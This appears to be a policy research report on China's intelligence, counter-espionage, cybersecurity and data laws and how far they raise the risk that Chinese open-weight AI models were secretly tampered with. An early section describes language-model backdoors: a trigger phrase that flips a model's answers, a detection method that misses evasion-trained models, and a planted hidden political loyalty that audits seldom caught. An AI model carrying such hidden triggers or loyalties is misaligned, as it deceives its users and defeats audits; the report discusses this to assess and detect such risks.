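# China's compelled-assistance laws, their recorded use against technology firms, and the probability of model tampering

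## State agencies, technology firms and the kinds of help a state can demand

Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to help the country's intelligence and security agencies. Critics of Chinese technology have long cited this duty as a reason to avoid Huawei's telecoms equipment, and they now cite it as a reason to avoid AI models from Chinese developers. The duty alone doesn't establish how likely it is that someone tampered with a given Chinese model before its release, because the statutes don't show how often the agencies invoke them, what they ask for, or whether they have ever asked an AI developer to change a model.

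A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American businesses, from startups to Fortune 500 companies, were adopting Chinese models because they were inexpensive, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems. The two chairmen compare the models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress paid to remove from American networks under a $5 billion programme, years after a 2012 warning. They expect models to be harder to trace than radios on cell towers, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from. Part of their case rests on origin alone, because developers' choices shape how a model behaves and, the chairmen write, those developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

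### Open weights and model tampering

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot among the Chinese developers whose open models now compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at lower prices. A bank that runs such a model on its own isolated computers sends nothing back to the developer, so the developer could influence the bank only through the files the bank downloaded.

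Model tampering means a deliberate, concealed change to a model, made before release, that harms its users. The standard example is a backdoor, a hidden feature that gives access or changes behaviour when a secret condition is met. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that has learned to answer that the capital of Peru is Lima even when the user suggests Quito. An attacker adds training examples that open with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and reward agreement with whatever the user suggested. The model then answers normally unless it sees that phrase, in which case it agrees that the capital is Quito. A tester would have to guess the phrase, which could be any combination of the roughly fifty thousand word-pieces in the model's vocabulary.

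Khilar found a way to read such phrases out of the weights without running the model, and it worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. But the method compares the suspect model with an earlier version that the auditor already trusts, and a developer who trains a model from scratch need not supply one. Khilar's test models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the method missed the trigger in all eight models that an attacker had trained specifically to evade it. Testers who can only converse with a model may do even worse. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty to one politician in versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. Their audits could not tell the altered models from ordinary ones unless the auditors knew whom the loyalty served, and even then they seldom caught it. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence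 that a model has not been tampered with, which is why people rely on what they know about the developer and its government.

### The agencies

Five state bodies are relevant here, three that do intelligence work and two that are regulators. The National Intelligence Law of 2017, the statute critics cite most, does not name the services it empowers. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, a paper from the Canadian intelligence service, explains that the law covers military intelligence and the intelligence organs of the state security and public security systems.

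The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence agency. Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, traces it to a 1983 merger of the police's counter-intelligence department and a Communist Party investigation department, and stresses that it began as a domestic service and has kept that focus. It hunts spies and watches dissidents with foreign links at home, and recruits agents and breaks into computer networks abroad. Joske and Jeon (2025), in *Redesigning state security*, count at least 20 numbered bureaus, only a handful of which have law-enforcement powers. They also think the ministry has probably set up a bureau for data and AI research in the past decade. Outsiders know little beyond this, and estimates of its staff range from 110,000 to 800,000.

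Firms would often deal with the MSS through its provincial departments, some of which are notorious for hacking. Until 2016, those departments answered partly to local authorities. Greitens reports that reforms in 2016 and 2017 moved control over appointments to higher levels of the ministry. A provincial government that wanted to shield a prized local technology company presumably has less say over the departments now.

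The Ministry of Public Security runs the police. According to Pei, its political security bureau and the local equivalents do most of China's domestic political spying, while the Ministry of State Security (MSS) has a secondary role and focuses on ethnic minorities and people with suspected foreign connections. So a demand for a Chinese user's chat records is more likely to come from the police than from the MSS. Military intelligence is separate from both ministries and answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

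Technology firms routinely deal with two regulators that are not spy agencies, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Cyberspace Administration of China. MIIT oversees telecoms and electronics and inspects consumer products. It has published its first list of smartwatches, cameras and similar devices that infringed users' rights, according to a legal newsletter on Mondaq. Chinese rules also require firms to report software flaws to the ministry. The Cyberspace Administration polices online content and data. Under its party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, it was one of the principal drafters of the Cybersecurity Law, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

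The regulators and the intelligence services share concerns. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out six AI risks in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first was the political risk of people using generative AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation. Chen also warned that American models were speeding up the discovery of software flaws. These two warnings suggest an interest in controlling what models output and learning about vulnerabilities early, though an official's published worries are a poor guide to covert operations.

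### The laws in order

Greitens cites Chen's count of more than 20 specialised national security laws under Xi Jinping, and over 110 other laws and regulations with security clauses. The laws below bear most directly on technology firms. Several descriptions follow *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 leaflet from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The leaflet gives an official American interpretation of the laws and is not intended as legal advice.

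- November 2014: the Counter-Espionage Law, one of the first security laws of the Xi period.
- July 2015: the National Security Law, which sets out security responsibilities for the whole of society.
- December 2015: the Counter-Terrorism Law.
- June 2017: the Cybersecurity Law, adopted the previous November, takes effect.
- June 2017: the National Intelligence Law takes effect; the legislature amends it in April 2018.
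- 2021: the Data Security Law, which ranks data by its importance to state security.
- 2021: the Personal Information Protection Law, on the handling of personal data.
- 2021: the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (the "vulnerability rules"), on reporting software flaws to the authorities.
- July 2023: a revised Counter-Espionage Law takes effect, with a wider definition of espionage.
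- July 2023: the Cyberspace Administration publishes a regulation on generative AI services.
- May 2024: a revised State Secrets Law takes effect.
- January 2026: the amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect, with higher fines and a new article on AI; the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes it as the law's first change since 2017.

The Canadian paper concludes that the National Intelligence Law mostly wrote down what the services already did, including compelling citizens to cooperate. An incident from 2010, before the law existed, can therefore be as informative as one from 2020, and a firm may not dare refuse an agency's demand even if the agency cites no statute.

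### Four kinds of demand

A state can demand several kinds of help from a technology firm. It can tell the firm to hand over data, such as a user's messages or location. It can tell the firm to censor, which includes removing other people's words and keeping silent about something the firm itself knows. It can require the firm to report vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. It can also have the firm alter a product so that it does something the customer has not agreed to. Model tampering at a government's request is an example of this last kind.

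Evidence that a firm has given the state one of these kinds of help does not show that it has given the others, though people often treat it that way. Baita, an invented company, runs a popular chat app in China and also publishes open-weight models. Over three years, the police ask Baita for the chat records of two hundred users, and it supplies them. The Cyberspace Administration tells it to stop its chatbot discussing the 1989 protests, and it complies. Its engineers find a flaw in their server software and report it to MIIT. Reporters document all of this. A hospital in Ohio runs one of Baita's open models on its own machines and wants to know whether the model contains a backdoor.

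Almost everything in that file would look the same if the weights were clean, because police would want records from any popular chat app and MIIT would want the flaw report from any software maker. Evidence should change the hospital's estimate only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when a backdoor exists than when none does. The file does show that Baita complies when officials ask. That is some evidence of tampering, since a company with a history of refusals would be a less promising partner for a secret project, but almost nothing in the file indicates that anyone proposed one.

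The demands also differ in the effort and risk they involve. A clerk can export two hundred chat histories in an afternoon, with no further work. To plant a backdoor, Baita would have to involve people who train the model, make the hidden behaviour survive later training, and leave the evidence on public servers, where any researcher could study it for years. Discovery could end the company's business abroad. The state would also have reason to hesitate, because Chinese hospitals may be running the same files. An agency might still judge a backdoor worth the risk, but willingness to export chat histories is a poor measure of willingness to plant one.

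Censorship is hard to classify because a developer may carry it out by retraining the model, in which case a regulator's demand changes the weights. Baita's silence about 1989 shows that officials can get a model's behaviour changed and that its engineers know how to do it, so it is better evidence about tampering than the chat records are. Unlike tampering, though, this censorship is not concealed. The rule is public, anyone can test for the result by asking about 1989, and the hospital can decide whether the censorship matters to it. Openly required censorship should therefore be counted separately from model tampering.

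The inference also fails in the other direction. If Baita had never given the police a single message, the hospital would still know little about the weights. The hospital would also have no stake in those messages, since its patients' data never passes through Baita's app. For an American who uses the app, though, the demand for data is the one to worry about.

### Compulsion and the things that resemble it

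Compulsion is a state demand that a firm cannot refuse without penalty, whether or not anyone cites a statute. The penalty might be a fine, a lost licence or the detention of an executive. Press reports and official statements often conflate compulsion with other ways a company's technology comes to serve a state, or appears to.

Some firms help voluntarily, out of patriotism or in the hope of favours. The National Intelligence Law provides for willing helpers, and the Canadian paper cites articles that promise protection, job placements and compensation for injury or death to people who assist intelligence work. Other firms help as a business. The MSS pays contractors to do some of its hacking, but this does not show that it can force a company in another line of business to help. Both kinds of help may still involve pressure, since a volunteer may have guessed what would follow a refusal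 and a contractor may have no safe way to quit. In their list of sources the MSS probably uses, Joske and Jeon separate information acquired from Chinese technology giants from hacked or leaked datasets, but "acquired" could mean that the companies gave, sold or surrendered the information.

Hacking a firm is easier, in principle, to distinguish from compelling its help. Greitens cites Salt Typhoon, a group that analysts link to the MSS and that American authorities said in 2024 had breached major US telecoms companies. Those companies were victims, and no Chinese law required them to help. An intruder could in principle alter a product without the company's knowledge, and customers would suffer the same harm as if the company had obeyed an order.

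Firms can also commit misconduct on their own account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using proxies and other workarounds to collect billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of output from American models and training their own systems on it. The advisory says this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls well short of a government demand. It also gives an ordinary commercial motive, faster development at lower cost. The accusation is relevant to how far a customer should trust these companies' word, but it does not show that the state directed them.

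Estimating the risk in a model that nobody has caught misbehaving requires knowing whether a past case involved compulsion, paid hacking or intrusion, because each is evidence about a different set of developers. A proven case of compulsion is evidence about every firm that the agency behind the demand could reach. A case of paid hacking is mainly evidence about firms in that line of work, and a case of intrusion is evidence about any developer with weak security, including American ones.

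## What Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires

Critics of Chinese technology usually quote the opening of Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. Tanner (2017) translates it in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* as requiring any organisation or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". They must also keep secret what they learn of that work. Other articles cover how an agency asks for help, what it may ask for and the consequences of refusing, and lawyers disagree about most of this.

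### From the request to the penalty

Suppose an officer from a provincial department of the MSS visits Baita, the invented AI developer. Article 14 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is one of the provisions the officer could use. It allows the agencies to demand "needed support, assistance, and cooperation" from organisations and citizens. English sources render the verb differently, so any argument based on its strength depends on a translator's choice. "Demand" is Tanner's word. China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2020), a summary of the amended law, uses "require". *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order by the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, that barred the use of federal subsidies on Huawei equipment, uses "request".

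Because Article 14 also covers citizens, the officer could bypass Baita's management and approach an engineer who has access to the training code. The FCC quotes a 2012 congressional report on Huawei and ZTE, which warned that Chinese intelligence services "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers". The NCSC (2023), the American counter-intelligence centre, warns that Chinese security laws may also compel Chinese nationals whom US firms employ locally to assist. In both cases, the state could approach employees even if the chief executive had sincerely promised to refuse.

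The officer could also offer Baita a deal. Article 12 lets the agencies set up cooperative relationships with individuals and organisations and entrust work to them. Article 9 provides for rewards, and Article 25 for compensation if helpers lose property. Because the National Intelligence Law covers compelled, paid and voluntary help, a news report that a company worked with the MSS under it would not show which kind of help the company gave.

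Articles 16 and 17 allow officers with approval and the right papers to enter restricted premises, question people and read or take files. Officers may also use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and set up their own equipment there, but they must return what they took, restore it to its former state and pay. Article 15 allows technical surveillance after a "strict" approval procedure, which the law does not describe. Tanner notes that the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 had already granted similar rights of entry and requisition.

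Under Article 28, if someone at Baita obstructs intelligence work, the agency can recommend that Baita discipline them, or the state security or police organs can issue a warning or detain them for up to fifteen days. If the conduct is also a crime, they face prosecution. The law sets no fines or licence penalties for companies, though other security statutes do carry fines.

### What counts as intelligence work

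Article 10 lets the agencies operate at home and abroad, by whatever means their work needs. Under Article 11, they collect information about acts that endanger China's national security or interests and that a foreign organisation or person carries out, directs, pays for or colludes in. They use this information to prevent, stop or punish such acts.

The reading of the whole law as defensive rests mainly on Article 11. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the *Financial Times* that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work under the law must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, writing for the website China Law Translate in 2024, notes that the law never defines "intelligence" and says Article 11 is probably the best guide to its meaning. He doubts that the drafters intended Article 7 to make people take an active part in gathering or sharing information.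 On this reading, the MSS could ask Baita about a user it suspects of working for a foreign service, but could not use Article 7 to enlist the company in stealing an American firm's designs.

Tanner sees a shift from defence to offence, because the Counter-Espionage Law required organisations to prevent and stop espionage, whereas the new law requires them to help the agencies conduct it. He also relies on Article 2, which ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which includes the economy, technology and culture. Article 2 also gives the agencies the task of supplying information for major national decisions. That information need not concern any foreign plot, so the article is hard to reconcile with a purely defensive law. Tanner therefore has the stronger case on the scope of the agencies' work.

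Popular accounts often go further than he does. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, treats Article 7 as an announcement that the Communist Party would compel citizens and companies "to steal secrets from the rest of the world". The text contains no such standing order. It requires people to help with work an agency is doing, and if no agency contacts an engineer, his only duty under it is to keep any secrets he learns.

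### The draft of May 2017

The legislature published a draft on 16 May 2017, took comments until 4 June and passed the law on 27 June. In the draft, the duty to help was in Article 6, which named "all state organs, armed forces, political parties, social organizations, enterprises, public institutions and citizens". The final version names only organisations and citizens.

Tanner interprets the drafters' removal of the explicit mention of enterprises as a concession. In *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling interprets it as the choice of a catch-all term, as does Carlsson in *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a briefing from Sweden's national China centre. The second interpretation is more convincing. A company is an organisation in ordinary usage, and Tanner himself doubted that the change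 would help foreign businesses much, since officials could still approach staff as individuals.

Other objections to the draft had no visible effect. Amnesty International's *China Submission to the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission* (2017) objected that the agencies needed approval for intrusive measures but not from an independent court, and that the police could detain people for up to fifteen days without judicial review. Jones Day's *A New Chinese National Intelligence Law Is On Its Way* (2017) also noted that the draft did not specify the approval procedures. The final law still omits them, and it still allows detention for up to fifteen days. Judging by China Justice Observer's summary, the 2018 amendment left the main powers in place.

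### Huawei's legal opinion

Much of the public argument about these articles comes from Huawei's effort to stay in Western telecoms networks. In May 2018 the company submitted to the FCC a 37-page opinion by two lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) lists the opinion's main claims, which are that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand backdoors, that the law protects companies' legitimate interests, and that the National Intelligence Law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad.

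Huawei later told the British parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed the opinion. The firm thought Zhong Lun had provided "a sound analysis", but added that it "is not authorised to advise on PRC law". *Lawfare by proxy*, an article by Sinopsis, a Czech group that follows Chinese influence, reports that the review itself carries a disclaimer that it should not be taken as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. The review therefore adds little to Zhong Lun's own authority.

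Sinopsis also reports that one of the two Zhong Lun authors is a Communist Party member with an official commendation, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. Zhong Lun could hardly have published the opposite conclusion, so its agreement with Huawei is weak evidence that Huawei is right, though this doesn't make its legal reasoning wrong. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania was under no such pressure, and his statement to the FCC largely supported Huawei.

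Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, published a long critique of the opinion in March 2019. The blog post *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* relays two of his objections. The first is that the Zhong Lun lawyers addressed demands from the central government but not those that provincial and local authorities might make. The second is that the law does not constrain the Chinese state anyway. The omission is a problem for Huawei because the MSS's provincial departments do much of its work.

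### Whether refusing to help is obstruction

Article 28 punishes obstruction, but the law doesn't define the word, so it is unclear whether Baita's engineer could be punished for simply refusing to help. Tanner notes that the text doesn't distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to support, assist or cooperate, and that no article gives anyone a right to decline. Daum draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own and that the penalties apply only to someone who obstructs.

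The structure of the law gives Daum some support. Article 7 imposes a duty to help and a duty to keep secrets. Article 29 specifically punishes leaking those secrets, but no article specifically punishes failing to help.

Article 28 penalizes anyone who "violates the provisions of this Law and obstructs" intelligence work. Refusing a demand under Article 14 is arguably a violation, and if the operation can't go ahead without Baita, the refusal also stops it. Keeping a server room locked against an officer with valid papers would be obstruction on almost any reading, but declining to spend six months retraining a model looks more like non-cooperation. Baita could try to argue the difference, but it would first have to make that argument to the state security or police organs, which themselves decide whether to issue a warning or detain someone. This uncertainty would probably push a company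 to comply almost as strongly as a clear penalty would.

### What "in accordance with law" limits

Both articles contain the phrase, but in Article 7 it qualifies the help that people give, while in Article 14 it qualifies the agencies' work, which must be lawful before they can demand anything. Daum suggests that the relevant laws might include the Personal Information Protection Law, so that an officer who wanted Baita's user records would also have to comply with it. Other articles restrict the agencies too. Article 8 requires them to protect the legitimate rights and interests of organisations. Article 19 forbids them from exceeding their powers, and Article 31 provides for punishment if they do. Zhong Lun's opinion relies on such safeguards.

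A confident company lawyer could cite these limits to ask for a written legal basis or to narrow a request. But several articles defer to "relevant state regulations" without naming them, and Tanner warned that officials might keep the implementing rules secret, which would make it hard for a company to show that an officer had broken them.

Article 27 of the law gives individuals and organisations the right to report abuses and obliges the authorities to investigate. Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand in the meantime, and he thought companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. According to Reynolds in *US Legal Expert*, however, Huawei's lawyers argued in a rebuttal of Clarke filed in November 2019 that the Administrative Procedure Law would let the company sue a government that forced it to install spyware. They cited a court directory with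 millions of cases in which firms had sought relief from official acts.

Chinese companies evidently do sue officials, but Reynolds mentions no suit against an intelligence agency, and a company can infer little about its chances against the MSS from a dispute over a building permit. Clarke replied that Chinese courts "are an arm of the state". The FCC quotes China's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, telling courts to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang anonymously that a company that wanted to refuse such a demand had no way to do so through the courts in China.

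### Whether the law covers subsidiaries abroad

The ordinary rule that a state legislates for its own territory supports Zhong Lun's view. Chinese officials have also encouraged this view. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work but said that China asks its companies "to strictly abide by local laws" when abroad.

Mannheimer Swartling argues that the National Intelligence Law has a much wider reach because, unlike the Cybersecurity Law, it is not limited to applying "within the territory" of China. International law generally assigns a company the nationality of its headquarters, so China could claim authority over the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese group. Chinese citizens who work for those subsidiaries would have duties of their own. The parent could also use its ordinary powers as owner to replace a subsidiary's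 directors with people who would comply. By the same reasoning, the law would cover an American company's Shanghai office but not its head office in the United States.

The firm acknowledges that it read an English translation and did not try to interpret the law as a Chinese court would, and it concluded only that subsidiaries "could be" subject to it. The FCC and Carlsson both draw on the firm's report, so their agreement with it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Clarke reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument, which holds even if the law does not apply outside China. He told Reynolds that a wholly owned subsidiary "has to do as it's told" by its parent, and that the parent has to do as the state tells it.

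Whether Article 7 covers a Chinese company's foreign offices seldom matters for open-weight models. If a developer trains its models in China, the intelligence agencies can easily reach its engineers, computers and unreleased weights. The legal status of its California office does not affect the file that a hospital in Ohio downloads. The question would matter for a company that had moved its training abroad but kept a Chinese parent.

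### Whether "support" could include altering a product

Zhong Lun told Yang that the National Intelligence Law does not compel "malicious activities" and that these would breach the privacy the constitution protects. Its lawyers are right that no Chinese law mentions backdoors. They can also cite how specific the National Intelligence Law is about other powers. It lists the premises, files, vehicles and buildings that officers may enter, read or borrow, and requires them to restore what they borrowed. Secretly and permanently altering a company's product is a far bigger intrusion than borrowing a vehicle. If the drafters had meant to authorise it, one would expect a clause on who approves it and who pays when customers find out.

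The opposing argument is that Article 14 is open-ended, because its only limit on the kind of help is that the help must be necessary. Articles 16 and 17 cover what officers themselves do, so they don't necessarily restrict what other people can do for them. The FCC saw no apparent limit on the type of assistance and noted that the text lacks the precision of a narrow law. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called Huawei's argument "disingenuous", because the absence of the word "backdoor" does not settle what a duty to cooperate includes.

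The wording allows either reading, though it fits some kinds of tampering better than others. The law concerns intelligence work, which in Articles 2 and 11 means gathering and handling information. A hidden feature that sent a foreign ministry's documents to the MSS would plausibly be support for that work. A model altered to give hospitals worse answers would be sabotage, and an officer who wanted it would struggle to find a basis in this statute, though the officer might not look for one.

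### Refusing a direct request

Commentators who dispute what Article 7 requires disagree much less about whether a company could refuse in practice. Daum, whose reading of Article 7 is among the narrowest, still thinks a company would find it difficult to meaningfully resist a direct request from the security services. Clarke holds that the state can put pressure on a company in many ways besides prosecution. Sinopsis regards refusal as "all but impossible, regardless of the actual letter of applicable laws". Carlsson argues that the obligation comes from power relations and custom, and concludes that the law makes no practical difference to Chinese citizens. Huawei's own expert on Chinese law told the FCC that his analysis was purely legal and left political realities aside.

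If they are right, the statute added little to the power the agencies already had. Older laws support that view. According to CNA, an American research organisation, the National Security Law of 2015 already required companies to cooperate on undefined "matters of national security". *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage*, an August 2017 briefing, described the new law as partly a catch-up measure that consolidated practices other countries had written into law decades earlier. The paper published by the Government of Canada partly contradicts this view, since it identifies "significant new principles" in the law alongside the old practice.

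This makes Article 7 much weaker evidence about AI models than its prominence suggests. For the state to compel a developer to tamper with a model, an agency has to make the demand and the developer has to comply. Article 7 mainly affects the likelihood of compliance, which political pressure had already made high. If an analyst puts the chance that Baita would obey at 80 percent on political grounds alone and raises it to 95 percent after reading the statute, the estimated risk of compelled tampering rises by less than a fifth. The chance that the MSS would ever ask Baita for a backdoor might be one in ten or one in ten thousand, and Article 7 provides almost no evidence about which is closer. Article 7 also covers every company in China, so it can't show that one developer is a greater risk than another.

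The law is some evidence that the agencies value cooperation from companies, since a government presumably wouldn't pass it without wanting the help. But the law would read the same if the agencies only ever asked for user records and office space.

Governments that cite only Article 7 may also have reasons for distrust that they don't publish. Sinopsis suggests that officials cite the statute because doing so is easier than explaining how the Party controls companies or revealing classified incidents. The FCC, for example, said that classified information supported its decision on Huawei. Outsiders can't give much weight to such evidence without seeing it.

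### The search for published uses

A search found no published case, ruling or penalty that applied Article 7 to a technology firm. The search used only English terms and did not cover Chinese court databases or official notices, where a ruling or penalty would most likely appear, so it does not rule out such a case.

As of 2019, people with better access had not found a published ruling either. Zhong Lun, which had a strong reason to cite a ruling in Huawei's favour, told Yang that such cases are rare in China and that it is normal for there to be no published precedent. The anonymous partner knew of no case in which a company had refused. The FCC cited no Chinese decision applying the intelligence law when it discussed the law in 2020. Carlsson's 2025 briefing on the law's consequences for companies names no enforcement case under it, and the detentions of foreigners she mentions fall under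 the Counter-Espionage Law.

The lack of published cases is stronger evidence about how often companies refused and were punished than about how often the authorities made demands. A company that complies gives the authorities nothing to punish, and Article 7 obliges it to keep quiet. There might be no published case even if the MSS had made a thousand requests since 2017 and every company had agreed. If companies had often refused and been punished, some trace would probably have surfaced, perhaps through an executive's family or a foreign business partner. Yang contrasts the Chinese record with that of Microsoft, which fought an American demand for data stored in Dublin and won on appeal. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to hand over data held overseas, but the dispute left a public record of what the government had asked for.

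## Duties and penalties in the counter-espionage, cybersecurity and data security laws

An MSS officer who wanted Baita's help could rely on the National Intelligence Law or on other statutes that oblige companies to help the police or the state security organs (the MSS and its local departments). Several of these other statutes are more precise about which companies must help, what they must do and the penalty for refusing. If any Chinese law required companies to alter products for the intelligence services, the requirement would most likely be in these more technical laws.

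### Inspections and evidence under the Counter-Espionage Law

Article 8 of the revised Counter-Espionage Law, officially translated in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), closely resembles Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. It requires citizens and organisations to support counter-espionage work and keep its secrets. Later articles give officers more specific powers. With approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above, they may inspect a company's electronic equipment and programs under Article 25, and read or take its documents and data under Article 26. They may take only what the assignment requires. At least two officers must attend and show their papers, and they must film important searches and seizures from start to finish.

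Some of these provisions are recent. The law firm briefing *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China* (Faegre Drinker, 2023) lists the collection of documents and data among the changes to the counter-espionage law, along with wider powers to inspect and seize IT systems, including software.

Suppose the MSS suspects that a user of Baita's chat app works for a foreign service. Article 32 of the Counter-Espionage Law requires Baita to provide evidence truthfully, and Baita "may not refuse". Article 41 also requires telecoms and internet companies to give "necessary support and assistance" in espionage investigations. Article 70 extends the law to the MSS's work against other acts that endanger national security, so the case need not involve spying. The official who signs the approval belongs to the service that wants the data.

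The second half of the law, also published by China Daily, sets out the penalties. If Baita withheld data, the state security organ would punish it under the Data Security Law. If Baita failed to give the support that Article 41 requires, it would be ordered to comply and either warned or publicly criticized. If it still refused, or if the circumstances were serious, it would face punishment under other laws. Anyone who intentionally obstructs an officer risks up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,400), or prosecution if the conduct is a crime.

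Other measures could do more damage. The MSS can bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if it thinks the person may harm national security once abroad. Article 54 also lets state security organs recommend that regulators suspend a company's business or revoke its licences. The article mostly concerns espionage, but its clause on licences refers to "a violation of this Law", so an official might try to use it against a company that had only refused to help.

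A company can challenge a penalty. Before imposing one, the state security organ must explain its facts and reasons and hear the company's defence. The company then has 60 days to ask for an administrative review and, if that fails, 15 days to sue. This process is clearer than any in the National Intelligence Law, but it covers only penalties and compulsory measures, so a company that objects to a request for help may have to refuse and be punished before it can appeal. Clarke regards the courts that would hear the case as an arm of the state.

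### Technical support and data

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security organs technical support and assistance in protecting national security and investigating crimes, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The article was numbered 28 until the amended law took effect in January 2026. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which includes Baita and probably most Chinese companies with a website.

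Article 30 requires only that the agencies act "in accordance with law". It doesn't describe the support or set out an approval procedure, so it is about as vague as the National Intelligence Law on the kind of help required. The law is clearer about the penalty for refusing, which is in Article 70. JETRO's *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), a Japanese translation from Japan's trade promotion agency, includes that article. The authorities first order the company to comply. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, they fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (up to about $74,000) and fine the responsible staff between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each.

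The 2025 amendment left the fine for refusing technical support unchanged but raised other fines sharply. According to the Library of Congress, an ordinary network operator whose security failures have grave consequences, such as a large data leak, now faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan, up from 100,000. The drafters may have left the fine for refusal alone because companies rarely refused, or they may have cared more about data leaks.

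The Data Security Law covers only data. Under Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2021), the police and state security organs may obtain data for national security or criminal investigations after "strict approval formalities", and the organisations concerned must cooperate. The article leaves the formalities to other state rules. Article 48 sets the same range of fines as the Cybersecurity Law, but the authorities can impose them after a first refusal.

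Under Article 36, Chinese authorities handle data requests from foreign courts and law-enforcement bodies, and a company may not hand over data stored in China without their approval (text on the Cyber Policy Portal). A company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, ten times the maximum for refusing the MSS, and can lose its licence. An American prosecutor who suspected a backdoor and asked for Baita's training records would therefore need Beijing's permission to get them, which makes tampering harder to prove but no more likely.

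The 2024 State Secrets Law adds narrower duties for network operators, who must cooperate with investigations into leaked secrets, report leaks they find and delete the material. The law therefore mainly concerns user data and censorship.

### Decryption under the Counterterrorism Law

The Counterterrorism Law of 2015 imposes the most technically specific duty. Fortune (2015) quotes it as requiring telephone companies and internet providers to supply "technical interfaces, decryption and other technical support and assistance" to agencies investigating terrorism. A technical interface is a connection through which officers can get information from a company's system.

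According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the usual fine under the law is 200,000 to 500,000 yuan for a company and up to 100,000 yuan for a responsible manager. In serious cases, the company's fine is at least 500,000 yuan, and the authorities can fine the manager up to 500,000 yuan and detain them for five to fifteen days. Hunton Andrews Kurth, another law firm, confirms that these heavier penalties apply to companies that fail to provide interfaces or decryption.

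The police ministry wants to extend this duty beyond terrorism. In January 2026 it published a draft cybercrime law (NPC Observer, *网络犯罪防治法*, 2026). Article 51 would require all network operators to provide interfaces and decryption for national security work and for criminal investigations in general. A company could be fined 5 million yuan and lose its business licence for a serious refusal. Another article would require AI service providers to watch for users who generate malicious code in bulk, keep records and report them to the police. The legislature had not enacted the draft by mid-February 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*.

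The table covers only laws in force.

| Provision | Who may demand what | Procedure | Penalty for refusal or breach | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law, Arts 26 and 32 | State security organs: documents, data and evidence | City-level approval for taking data; two officers with papers | For withholding data, as under the Data Security Law; for obstruction, up to 10 days' detention and RMB 30,000 | Hearing, review within 60 days, then lawsuit within 15 |
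| Counter-Espionage Law, Art 41 | State security organs: "necessary support" from telecoms, internet and delivery firms | Must be a lawful espionage investigation | Order to comply, with a warning or public criticism; penalties under other laws if the firm still refuses or the case is serious | As above |
| Cybersecurity Law, Art 30 | Police and state security organs: technical support from network operators | No approval step stated | Order to comply; then RMB 50,000–500,000, plus 10,000–100,000 for responsible staff | General administrative law |
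| Data Security Law, Art 35 | Police and state security organs: data | "Strict approval", not described | RMB 50,000–500,000, plus 10,000–100,000 for responsible staff | General administrative law |
| Data Security Law, Art 36 | No demand for help; firms need approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police | Approval by the competent Chinese authority | RMB 100,000–1 million; up to 5 million and loss of licence if serious | General administrative law |
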